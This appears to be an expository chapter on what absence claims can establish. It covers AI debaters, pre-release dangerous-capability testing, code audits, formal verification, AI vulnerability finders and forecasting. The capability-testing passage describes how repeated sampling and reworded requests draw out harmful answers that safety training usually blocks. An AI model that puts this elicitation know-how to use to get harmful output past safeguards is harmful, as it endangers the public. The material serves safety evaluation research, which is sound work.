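On the science questions, the model missed only 8% of the flawed solutions, but it also marked 42% of the correct ones as flawed, so a debater like this would often claim a mistake where there was none. How often it names the right error is a better guide to how well it finds flaws. If a solution is 50% likely to be flawed, and an opponent who can locate 65% of flaws finds none, there is still a 26% chance that the solution is flawed.

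The 65% may understate the model's ability, because even a well-informed reader can disagree with the experts about which step went wrong first. When a model was given both the correct and the flawed solution, its account of the first error matched the experts' in only 74% of cases.

Flawed arguments for correct verdicts were the hardest. Recchia and colleagues selected arguments with faulty reasoning but the right verdict on whether a program was correct. The best model identified the expert's objection in 24% of them, and a second human expert did so in 26%. These low figures may partly reflect disagreement about what counts as the flaw. The models date from 2024 and early 2025. In a later version, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) also tested Claude Opus 4, which did slightly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the three datasets in the table.

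### "Testing found no dangerous capability"

Before releasing a model, a developer may report that testers could not get it to give usable instructions for a chemical weapon. This is an absence claim based on a failed search. The search's sensitivity depends on elicitation, the testers' effort to bring out whatever the model can do. They may reword requests, sample many answers, give the model tools or train it further.

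Testers must meet the same conditions as a good opponent. They need the skill to recognise a dangerous answer and to write requests that might produce one. They also need a reason to find one, which a developer about to release a product may lack, and more access than a chat window gives. A refusal is especially weak evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because a model can refuse to do something it is able to do.

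The number of answers also matters. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small models, without any tricks to get around their safety training. They first took one answer to each request, always using the model's most likely next word, and then took 10,000 answers to each with the usual randomness.

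| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A program judged the answers, and even rare mistakes add up over 10,000 attempts at each request. If it wrongly called one in 10,000 harmless answers harmful, it would flag 63% of the requests by mistake. Its error rate on Olmo-3-7B's answers must have been lower than that, but some of the increase may still come from such errors.

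Taking 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to produce an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often, then correct for the alteration. Suppose that 50 of 500 answers from the unsafe version are harmful, and that the unsafe version was 1,000 times as likely as the original to give each of those 50. The estimated probability of a harmful answer from the original is then 10% divided by 1,000, or 0.01%. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The method requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers often lack. Angell and colleagues also found that harmless-looking changes to a request's wording could change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so a low estimate for one wording is weak evidence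 about others.

"The model can't do this" and "the model hardly ever does this" need different evidence. A single set of working instructions refutes the first claim, even if it took 10,000 attempts to find, but is little evidence for or against the second.

### Behaviours too rare to appear in a test

If 900 test requests produce no harmful answer, the rule of three puts the failure rate below about 0.33%. That still allows up to 300 harmful answers in 90,000 similar requests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) learn more from the same test by measuring how close each request came to producing a harmful answer.

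For each request, they estimate the elicitation probability p, the chance that an answer shows the behaviour. Most of the danger comes from the few requests with the highest values, so they study how the highest value grows as the number of requests rises:

1. They measure p for every request in the test and keep the ten highest values.
2. They convert each value to a score, −log(−log p).
3. They plot the scores against the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high, and fit a straight line.
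4. They extend the line to a share of 1/n, where n is the number of requests expected after release, and convert the score back to a probability.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, explains why the points should be close to a straight line for many kinds of data. On such a line, −log p shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold.

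For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, the tenth-highest probability is one in a million and the highest is one in 10,000. Written as powers of ten, these have exponents of −6 and −4, and the second is two-thirds the size of the first. The forecast applies the same ratio to each tenfold increase in the number of requests. For the worst of 10,000 requests, it gives an exponent of −2.67, or a probability of about 0.2%. For the worst of 100,000, it gives −1.78, or about 1.7%. A tester who took one answer to each of the 1,000 requests would almost certainly have seen no counterexample.

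Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability, compared with 72% across all their test sizes. With a forecast of 1.7%, the true probability might therefore be anywhere from 0.17% to 17%. The method underestimated the probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the requests.

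In most of these tests, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of one particular sentence, such as a recipe for chlorine gas, because a model's software can report that directly. This shortcut misses the many other ways a model could word the same recipe. In a smaller test, they sampled whole answers and looked for a keyword, and their forecasts were still fairly accurate, with an average error of 17 percentage points.

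Small risks also add up, even when no single request looks dangerous. If each of 30,000 requests has a 0.01% chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 95%.

Testers can instead search directly for a request that brings out the behaviour, or train the model to show it. Jones and colleagues point out that such a search can find failures too rare to matter in use, and can miss others by looking at the wrong kind of request or stopping too soon. Their method avoids the search but assumes that later requests resemble the test requests. They checked it only for up to a thousand times as many requests as in the test, while companies answer billions. Someone who rewrites each failed request after seeing the model's answer isn't drawing requests at random, so that person may succeed sooner than the fitted line predicts.

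## What does a clean code review or security audit establish?

Security auditors look for flaws, and when they find none, readers often confuse three claims. "We found no flaw" describes a search, and the auditor's records can support it. "This code contains no flaw of these classes" is an absence claim about a fixed text, and it can be proved for some classes. No audit can establish that "the program is secure", because that claim also covers the hardware, the settings, the people who hold the passwords and attacks nobody has thought of yet.

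### Testing and proof

In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) made the classic argument that testing can serve "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence!" His example was a computer at his university that multiplied two 27-bit numbers in some tens of microseconds. There are 2⁵⁴ pairs of such numbers, so trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. Any practical test would cover a negligible fraction of them and might miss a whole class of critical cases.

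Testing can prove a function correct if it has a finite number of inputs and every one is tested, as *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out. At a billion multiplications a second, Dijkstra's multiplier would now take about seven months to test. But modern processors multiply 64-bit numbers, and testing every pair at that speed would take about 10²² years. Dijkstra's argument was about testing a program without looking inside it. His remedy was to reason about the program's structure.

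Formal verification carries out that kind of reasoning in full. Its practitioners write a specification, which states in mathematical logic what a program should do, and then construct a proof that the code meets it for every input. A program called a proof checker accepts each step of the proof only if it follows from the rules of logic. Writing the proof may take years, but checking it is mechanical. The reader has to trust the checker and the statement it checked, but not whoever wrote the proof.

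The best-known example is the seL4 microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls access to memory and hardware. The seL4 project states that the C code of its verified configurations does exactly what is specified and nothing more. This rules out whole classes of common mistakes, such as buffer overflows, in which a program writes data past the end of the memory set aside for it.

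The original seL4 paper, Klein (2009), assumed that the compiler, which turns C into machine code, was correct. For some processors, an automatic tool now also checks the compiler's output. The table is based on seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*.

| Part of the system | What the proofs cover or assume |
|---|---|
| Specification | The code matches it, but it may not capture everything users expect |
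| C code | Covered, about 10,000 lines |
| Compiler | Output checked on supported processors with the right settings |
| Assembly code | About 340 lines on ARM processors, assumed correct |
| Start-up code | About 1,200 lines, assumed correct |
| Hardware | Assumed to work as modelled, without tampering |
| Leaks of secrets | Covered for storage inside the kernel, but not for timing |

According to the seL4 project, nobody has found a functional defect in the verified code since the proof was completed in 2009, while small defects have turned up in every class of unverified code. The developers made this count themselves, but the pattern is unsurprising. Andronick, in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean*, warns that downloading seL4 does not give someone a verified kernel, because the proofs hold only for certain configurations. Heiser (2026) calls the kernel "bug-free in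 a strong sense (subject to assumptions)".

The same pattern appeared in April 2026 in lean-zip, a compression program that AI agents had written and proved correct in Lean, a language for both programs and proofs. One theorem states that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break the program with 105 million generated inputs. They exposed no memory errors in the verified code, but they exposed one in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every such proof assumes is correct. They also exposed a way to crash lean-zip's archive-file reader, which nobody had proved anything about.

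The checker can also go wrong. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows how the security company Trail of Bits got Lean to accept a nonsensical proof of the theorem. Lean's logic and its compiled code gave different results for one operation on text, and anything can be proved from a contradiction. The core that checks proofs was not at fault. The trick needed an option that makes Lean trust the compiler, and that option appeared in Lean's list of the proof's assumptions. Someone who receives a machine-checked proof should therefore read the list of assumptions as well as the theorem.

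### Planting flaws

Most software has no such proof, so the auditor has to estimate what remains. One way, called seeding, is to measure the reviewer's search sensitivity with planted flaws:

1. Someone other than the reviewer plants S flaws in a copy of the code and keeps a list.
2. The reviewer examines the copy without seeing the list, and finds s of the planted flaws and n real ones.
3. The share s/S estimates the reviewer's sensitivity.
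4. Dividing n by that share estimates the number of real flaws.

If a reviewer finds 15 of 20 planted flaws and also finds 30 real ones, the review's sensitivity is about 75%, which suggests 40 real flaws, ten of them undetected. But with only 20 planted flaws, the 95% interval for the sensitivity runs from 51% to 91%, so the total number of real flaws could be from 33 to 59.

When the reviewer finds no real flaws, the division gives zero whatever the sensitivity, which is too optimistic. It is more useful to ask how easily the reviewer could have missed a few. At 75% sensitivity, and if misses are independent, a reviewer would miss a single flaw 25% of the time, both of two flaws about 6% of the time, and all of three less than 2% of the time.

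All this assumes that planted flaws are as hard to find as real ones, but they are often easier to find. *OpenAnt* (2026), a paper on an AI system that looks for vulnerabilities, cites research in which detectors were on average 10.5% more accurate on a synthetic benchmark than on real projects. An auditor can test the assumption by planting flaws of several classes and comparing the reviewer's success on each, since a high detection rate for memory errors doesn't show that the reviewer would also find missing permission checks.

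Old versions of a program offer more realistic seeds because they contain real flaws that somebody has since found. Help Net Security's *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices with no vendor left to patch them* (2026) reports such a test by the security company Forescout, which used Claude models to examine ten networking components found in industrial and medical equipment. The system rediscovered 33 of 82 known vulnerabilities, or 40%, and did best on memory errors in code that handles network traffic. The researchers used records from earlier investigations to help write its search rules, so it may do worse on flaws unlike the ones in those records.

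### Comparing two reviewers

Capture-recapture needs no planted flaws. Ecologists invented it to count animals: they mark the ones they catch, release them, and see how many of the next catch have marks. *Defect Management Strategies in Software Development* (2012) describes the version for code, in which two reviewers read the same program separately. If the first finds A flaws, the second finds B, and C of them are the same, the estimated total is

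A × B / C

Suppose the first reviewer finds 20 flaws, the second finds 15, and 10 are shared. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's 20, so the second reviewer's 15 are probably about half of all the flaws, which puts the total at about 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. Together the two found 25 different flaws, so about five are still unfound.

We can apply the formula to Forescout's figures if we treat the earlier researchers as the first reviewer and the AI system as the second. The researchers had found 82 flaws and the AI system found 99, with 33 in common, which gives an estimated total of 246. Together they found 148 distinct flaws, so about 98 would remain undiscovered. The estimate assumes that both lists cover the same code, and Forescout did not make this calculation.

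The formula works only if the program does not change between the reviews, the lists contain no false alarms, and somebody can recognise two reports of the same flaw. The second reviewer must also be equally likely to find a flaw whether or not the first reviewer found it. If the reviewers divide the work, say one reading the login code and the other the file handling, they will find few of the same flaws and the estimate will be too high, which is less dangerous than an estimate that is too low.

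Imagine 100 flaws, 50 of them easy to find and 50 hard. Each reviewer has a 90% chance of finding any easy flaw and a 10% chance of finding any hard one. On average, each finds 50 flaws, and 41 of these are found by both, so the formula estimates a total of 61. Together they have found 59 different flaws, which suggests that two are left, when there are actually 41. The estimate is wrong because the same flaws are hard for both reviewers, even though neither copied the other.

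This problem is likely to be severe with two copies of one AI model, because they learned from the same data. In the extreme case, both find the same 20 flaws, and the formula gives an estimated total of 20 × 20 / 20 = 20, implying that none remain, however many flaws neither copy can detect.

More elaborate models help a little. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes versions that account for differences in how hard flaws are to find or in how good testers are at finding them. These versions need more reviewers, and *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) gives four as the minimum for a suitable estimate. No version can count flaws that none of the reviewers could have found. The practical test is to bring in a reviewer who works differently and see whether the number of new flaws found exceeds the estimate.

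Something like this test happened to curl, a data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices. On 24 August 2026 its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that Anthropic's Mythos could find nothing more in it and that OpenAI's Codex Security listed no findings. Fort (2026), in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, says that his company AISLE's AI system then produced 29 reports. (A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.) Within days, curl's security team accepted six of the reports as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Fort was advertising a product, but curl's own team judged the reports. In October, Stenberg (2026) announced another 22 vulnerabilities for the next release, one of them rated "high", a level the project had used only twice since 2021. Some of the 22 may have been in new code.

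If both lists are empty, the formula becomes 0 × 0 / 0, which is undefined. The lists match, but that doesn't show how much either tool can detect.

### What a fuzzer has not yet seen

A fuzzer is a program that feeds generated inputs to other software, often thousands a second, and watches for crashes. After a day without a crash, the tester would like to know how likely the next input is to reveal something new. *STADS* (2018) applies an old statistical tool to this question, the Good-Turing estimator:

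chance that the next input shows new behaviour ≈ behaviours seen exactly once / number of inputs

"Behaviour" here might mean a particular path through the program's code. The formula works because the next input is about as likely to show a new behaviour as a randomly chosen earlier input would have been if it had come last. That earlier input would have shown a new behaviour if no other input had shown the same one. The share of such inputs is the number of behaviours seen exactly once divided by the number of inputs.

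In the paper's example, the estimate fell from 7 in a million after twelve hours of fuzzing to 0.8 in a million after a day. At 1,000 inputs a second, the fuzzer would find new behaviour about every two and a half minutes at the first rate and every 21 minutes at the second. Most new behaviour is harmless, so the estimate is an upper limit on the chance that the next input reveals a vulnerability. It isn't the chance that the program contains one, and a determined attacker will try far more than one input.

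The estimator assumes that the inputs are independent draws from one fixed source. Many fuzzers deliberately violate this assumption by altering inputs that have just reached new behaviour. A tester can check the estimate by writing it down, running another ten million inputs and counting the new behaviours that appear.

*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) limits the estimate to attackers whose resources and fuzzer are no better than the tester's. It does not cover an attacker who reaches the code in a different way. Trail of Bits' *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* (2026) describes how an OpenAI model tested zlib, a compression library that Google's OSS-Fuzz service was already fuzzing. The model wrote a new harness, the small program that passes inputs to the library, and found bugs in states that arise only when the operating system temporarily stops accepting data.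 An estimate based on the old harness, however low, would not have covered these bugs.

Fuzzers also miss flaws that don't disrupt the program, such as one that lets a customer read another customer's invoices. An AI system from Palo Alto Networks reported 14,090 vulnerabilities in 3,915 open-source projects, and only 8% were of the kinds fuzzers usually catch, according to Help Net Security's *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs* (2026). The company didn't name any of the affected projects, so outsiders can't check the count.

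### How well do AI reviewers do on known flaws?

When a model is tested on known flaws, its training data may have included descriptions of them, and recalling a flaw is easier than finding it. Researchers call this problem contamination. Tests with planted flaws avoid it.

Zibaeirad and Vieira (2026), in *Calibration Without Comprehension*, tested eight language models and 15 specially trained variants on 834 samples of code from the Linux kernel. The best detection score was 52.1%, compared with 50% for guessing, and the models almost never named the exact type of flaw. Contamination gave no measurable advantage, but the models had hardly any success for it to explain. They judged code samples, whereas Forescout's system could also run the software.

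*Sifting the Noise* (2026) found much better results on a different task. Its AI agents did not look for flaws themselves but judged which alarms from a conventional scanner were real. The study checked for contamination in three ways:

- It gave the models only the identifiers of the test cases and asked which were vulnerable. They scored between 49.8% and 51.6%, so they had not memorised the answers.
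- It searched 15,636 records of the agents' work for remarks that they had seen a case before, and found none.
- It tested the agents on five projects with flaws introduced and fixed 10 to 12 months after the models' training data ended. They still scored 95.5% on F1.

A filter like this can reduce false alarms, but it can't recover a flaw that the scanner never flagged. Its score is therefore no evidence about how many flaws the whole process missed.

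Other studies could only limit the problem. *RealVuln* (2026) uses 26 public projects that the models had probably seen, and adds 120 traps, which are pieces of safe code that a scanner might wrongly flag. Remembering that a file has a vulnerability does not help a scanner with a trap in the same file, but it can still inflate the number of real flaws the scanner finds. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) mostly uses versions of real projects released after the models' training cutoffs, although a new version of a program is largely old code.

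A correct verdict can also rest on bad reasoning. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) tested whether memorised answers explained this by collecting extra vulnerabilities dating from after the models' training. The models made reasoning errors about as often on these as on the others, so memorisation alone does not explain the errors.

False alarms are easier to count, provided that somebody examines every report. The table gives three cases from 2026.

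| Review | Reported vulnerabilities | Confirmed | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forescout, ten networking components | 312 | 99 | 32% |
| Mythos, curl, May | 5 | 1 | 20% |
| Anthropic's OSS Scanner, curl, November | 45 | 5 | 11% |

Forescout confirmed its own findings, while curl's maintainers judged the other two sets. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* reports that the maintainers classed 36 of the 45 reports as real bugs but not vulnerabilities. Three were not bugs, and one was completely wrong, recommending a change that would have created the flaw it warned about. Counted as bug reports, 41 of the 45 were right. Stenberg adds that the project had recently raised its bar for calling something a vulnerability. The error rate therefore depends partly on who decides, as with relevance in the Redgrave dispute.

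### Old flaws in audited software

In 2026, AI systems found many old flaws in programs with a reputation for careful review. OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had a 27-year-old flaw that could crash a machine. VentureBeat reports that audits and fuzzing had missed it, and that Mythos found it in a search that cost about $20,000. In January, the developers of OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the web's traffic, fixed twelve flaws that AISLE's system had found. Some dated from 1998, according to TechRadar's *One job where AI stepping up isn't such a problem*. A serious flaw in the web server NGINX had been there since 2015. According to ITPro's *AI discovers another decade-old security flaw*, Microsoft researchers reported 59 bugs in parts of the Linux kernel, with an average age of more than eight years.

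These cases show that the earlier audits missed flaws. They can't show how often a clean audit is wrong, because discovered flaws make the news and searches of old code that find nothing seldom do.

"Audited" may also mean less than it seems to. Hindustan Times' *AI Is Finding Bugs That Hackers Can Exploit. Get Ready for Bugmageddon* quotes Niels Provos, who wrote the faulty OpenBSD code as a doctoral student: "Who knows then the last time a human even looked at it." Several teams found the NGINX flaw independently. This might be the large overlap expected when a search is nearly complete, or it might equally mean that the teams had similar tools.

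Some critics doubt that every such find was a discovery. flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* argues that a flaw credited to Mythos came from code that FreeBSD, another operating system, shared with software from MIT. MIT had fixed its own copy in 2007, and the critic says the model retrieved this fix from its training data. The shared history doesn't prove that the model did so. FreeBSD's users needed the repair either way, but if the critic is right, the case is weak evidence of how well the model finds flaws that haven't already been published in similar code.

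### Wording the report

The Mythos report on curl was more careful than most headlines about it. As quoted in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026), it gave the amount of code (178,000 lines in two folders), listed the parts covered, and said that AI agents had read the files without conventional scanning software. The result was "Zero memory-safety vulnerabilities found." About six weeks later, curl fixed a record 18 vulnerabilities in one release. *Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet* (Paganini, 2026) lists memory safety among the problems. The report's statement was true, but it would probably have been false without the word "found".

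A useful audit statement might read: "From 2 to 13 November 2026, two people and one AI model examined the login and file-reading code at commit 4f2a9c, 18,000 lines, with the default settings. They did not examine plug-ins, outside libraries or the installer. They looked for memory errors, injected commands and missing permission checks, but not for timing leaks. The people spent 120 hours, and the model read every file three times. A fuzzer ran on the file-reading code for 48 hours. Of 20 planted flaws, the reviewers found nine of the ten memory errors and four of the ten missing permission checks, and they found no real flaws."

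The report should name the commit, which is one saved state of the code, because software changes quickly. By Stenberg's count, the curl project merged 476 commits in the 42 days before its October release, and an audit of an earlier commit covers none of those changes. The settings matter too, as in seL4, where a proof for one configuration does not carry over to another. For an AI reviewer, the report should also give the model and its version, the instructions and the number of runs, so that someone else can repeat the search or choose a different one.

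Auditors leave out the result for planted flaws more often than any other part, and here it changes how to read the last sentence. The reviewers would probably have found a single memory error if the code had contained one, but they would more likely than not have overlooked a single missing permission check. The owner should therefore pay for another review of the permission checks before releasing the program.

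## How can a forecast be judged before the event?

A forecaster cannot examine the event she predicts, whereas a code auditor can at least read the code. Suppose a journalist predicts that a harbour ferry will close by 2030. She quotes the operator's accounts, which show six years of falling passenger numbers, and a council minute recording that the ferry's subsidy will end in 2028. Readers can check both quotations, which support her premises, but no document can yet confirm that those premises will lead to a closure. A new subsidy or a housing estate across the harbour could save the ferry.

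Waiting until 2030 may not settle the matter either, because a single outcome can refute a forecast only if the forecaster said 0% or 100%.

One outcome also gives little evidence about which of two forecasters is better. The company Good Judgment sells predictions by "Superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records. According to Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026), they gave the Democrat Josh Turek a 52% chance of winning in Iowa, while the prediction market Polymarket gave him 43%. Turek won. A reader who had thought the two probabilities equally likely to be right should now favour the Superforecasters' figure by only 55% to 45%.

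### The Brier score

To compare forecasters over many questions, researchers turn each probability and outcome into a number. The usual choice is the Brier score:

(p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. A forecast of 50% always scores 0.25, and a forecast of 100% scores 0 or 1. In Iowa, the Superforecasters scored (0.52 − 1)², or 0.23, and Polymarket scored (0.43 − 1)², or 0.32. A forecaster's overall score is the average over all questions.

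The square gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If someone believes that an event has probability q but reports r, the score to expect is

q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = (r − q)² + q(1 − q)

The reported probability r affects only the term (r − q)², which is smallest when r equals q. Someone who believes 70% can expect a score of 0.21 for saying so, 0.25 for saying 50% and 0.30 for saying 100%. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if people get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. The plain distance between p and o is not a proper scoring rule, because the same person would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70% but only 0.30 for reporting 100%. Exaggeration can also help under the Brier score if a contest rewards only the winner, because bold forecasts are more likely to finish first as well as last.

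### What has to be on record

A forecast needs a date, a rule for deciding the outcome and a probability recorded in advance, or nobody can score it later. The blog Astral Codex Ten runs a yearly contest and asks readers for questions with an objective answer and a source that settles it. Its post *Suggest Questions For The 2027 ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest* gives "Will 2027 be especially hot?" as a weaker question than whether a named NASA dataset will rank 2027 as the warmest year on record.

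Good Judgment's comparison meets these conditions. It took both sets of probabilities from the day before the election and scored them on 16 Senate races. The Superforecasters averaged 0.086 and Polymarket 0.101, on the assumption that the Democrat would win Alaska, where the result was still open. (If she lost, the Superforecasters' lead would grow.)

Iowa alone accounts for about two-fifths of the lead. If Turek had lost, the lead would have shrunk from 0.015 to about 0.004. The comparison also depends on the date, so anyone who chooses the date after seeing the results can choose a flattering one. A week before the election, the Superforecasters gave the eventual winner in Kansas 52% and Polymarket gave him 38%, a difference of 0.15 in their Brier scores. By the last day the figures were 55% and 53%, and the difference was 0.02.

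### Contradictions between forecasts

A reader who can't wait for the outcome can ask the forecaster related questions and look for contradictions in the answers. Suppose a forecaster gives each of two parties a 60% chance of winning an election that one of them must win. Someone who could bet at those odds could sell, for 60 cents each, one bet that pays $1 if the first party wins and another that pays $1 if the second wins. They would collect $1.20 and pay out $1 whoever won.

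Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, use such a guaranteed profit, called arbitrage, to measure how badly forecasts contradict each other. In their version, the forecaster's probabilities are prices that a trader can move. Moving a price from a to b earns the trader log(b/a) if the event happens and log((1 − b)/(1 − a)) if it does not. Here the trader's best choice is to move both prices to 50%:

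- On the party that wins, the trader earns log(0.5/0.6), a loss of 0.182.
- On the party that loses, the trader earns log(0.5/0.4), a gain of 0.223.

The trader's total profit is 0.041 whichever party wins. Paleka and colleagues count a contradiction once the profit reaches 0.01, about what a trader could make from forecasts of 50% and 60%. An error of the same size yields more profit when the probabilities are near 0% or 100%. Forecasts of 89% and 1%, for example, also miss a total of 100% by ten points, but the profit is 0.057.

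They used ten kinds of check. One, described above, compares the forecasts for a question and its opposite. Another tests conditional probabilities. If a forecaster gives a bill a 50% chance of passing the lower house, and a 40% chance of becoming law if it does, they must give a 20% chance to both happening. OpenAI's o1-mini, then among the best reasoning models, gave contradictory forecasts for more than half of the questions paired with their opposites.

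Paleka and colleagues then compared these contradictions with accuracy on questions settled by August 2024. The table shows how closely the two were correlated across their AI forecasters. A positive figure means the more consistent forecasters tended to have better Brier scores.

| Measure | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions written from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probabilities | 0.92 | 0.71 |
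| A question and its opposite | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| "Either event happens" | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Error rate on MMLU, a general knowledge exam | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The exam in the last row has nothing to do with forecasting, yet it predicted accuracy almost as well as the ten checks combined, so part of the correlation exists because better models do better in general. The conditional check predicted accuracy much better than the exam did, but the study covered few forecasters, all from 2024.

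Forecasts that contradict each other can't all be right, but consistency doesn't make forecasts accurate. Someone who gives the parties 90% and 10% passes the check even if those figures should be reversed. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything also passes several of the checks, but fails the conditional check because 50% of 50% is 25%, not 50%. This may help explain why the conditional check tracked accuracy so well.

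A developer can also train a model to pass consistency checks. Paleka and colleagues built a program that adjusted GPT-4o mini's answers to remove one kind of contradiction. Those contradictions became less common, but the forecasts did not reliably become more accurate or more consistent in other ways. The researchers suggest having an opponent pick the checks that a model is most likely to fail. They also published 3,000 checks on questions that will be settled by 2028. Researchers will then be able to test whether consistency predicts accuracy over several years.

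### Base rates and other people's forecasts

A forecast can be compared with the base rate, which is the share of similar cases in which the event happened. If a contractor reopened 12 of its last 40 bridges on time, or 30%, a forecaster who gives the next one a 90% chance needs to explain what is different. The base rate also provides a standard for judging scores later. If an event happens in 10% of cases, someone who says 10% every time will average a Brier score of 0.09, so a forecaster who scores 0.09 on those questions has shown no skill.

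The comparison can fail because people disagree about which cases are similar, or because the world is changing. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that top forecasters, human and AI, have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem (a famous unsolved problem in mathematics) within the year, which the blog counts as a failure. Some experts reply that events given a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty, and that the repeated misses may all come from one mistake about AI in general.

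Reciprocal scoring replaces the missing outcome with the judgement of other skilled people. Two groups answer the same question separately, and forecasters score well if they come close to the other group's typical answer. A forecaster who expects the others to be careful and well informed will do best by working out the truth, because the others' answers should be close to it.

That reasoning fails when she knows something they don't. If her private information points to 80% but she expects the other group to say 60%, she should report 60%. If both groups share a mistake, the method rewards everyone for repeating it. Everyone could also copy a published market price without doing any research.

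*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a 2021 experiment in which Karger and colleagues, who invented reciprocal scoring, randomly assigned people to that method, a proper scoring rule or no scoring. Reciprocal scoring produced significantly more accurate forecasts than no scoring. Compared with the proper rule, its forecasts were slightly but not significantly less accurate, and people spent as much time and consulted as many sources. However, the set-up was closer to scoring people against a stand-in for the truth than to two groups predicting each other. A further study covered an outcome that nobody could observe, so it illustrated how to use the method but not whether the answers were right.

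### How good were AI forecasters in 2026?

The main public comparison is ForecastBench, an ongoing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). Half of its questions come from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In July 2026, FRI's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41 in a test of equal accuracy.

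Failing to find a difference does not show that there is none, as Altman and Bland argued about "negative" medical trials. FRI itself wrote "likely" and warned that its human forecasts dated from 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers, although discussion and updating normally improve their forecasts. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but FRI accepts that its own comparison grows less reliable with time and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

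The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* projected parity for November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027. Parity came about four months early if it means being statistically indistinguishable from the 2024 forecasts, but July's results can't show whether LLMs match superforecasters who work in teams and update their forecasts, which is another possible meaning of parity.

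Good Judgment also asked whether AI systems were just copying market prices, which ForecastBench shows to most participants. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the public data, calculated the score a system would get by only copying these prices. The figures below are for market questions in August 2026, on an index where 100 is perfect.

| Forecaster | Index |
|---|---|
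| Always 50% | 50 |
| ForecastBench's own AI models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| The price they saw, submitted unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters (2024) | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's best system | 76.6 |

Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price they were shown. None did significantly better once Dominus allowed for the number of tests, and only Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close. Dominus argues that these two deserve a more lenient test because other people had singled them out beforehand. That argument holds for the superforecasters, who were always the human standard, but FRI had singled out Cassi's system for its rank on the same leaderboard.

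Metaculus, a forecasting site, has professionals and AI systems answer the same questions each season to keep its human comparison up to date. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that was far from statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in summer 2026.

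An AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, the site's open tournament, for the first time on 5 September 2026. AIs also came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. While the tournament was still running, Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a writer who works with an AI forecasting company, called such successes "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head contests.

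### Leaks in tests on past events

Live contests take months, so researchers often test AI systems by asking them to forecast past events as if from an earlier date. This is called backtesting, and it works only if nothing reveals the outcome to the system.

The model's training data may include the outcome. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) explains that telling a model to ignore information from after a given date fails, because the model can't reliably identify which information that is. Paleka and colleagues avoided this problem by using only events that happened after every model's training data ended.

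A search engine can leak the answer even when it is limited to older pages. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a search that returned an article on how the Electoral College works. The article was relevant to that search only because of the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, so its appearance hinted at what would happen.

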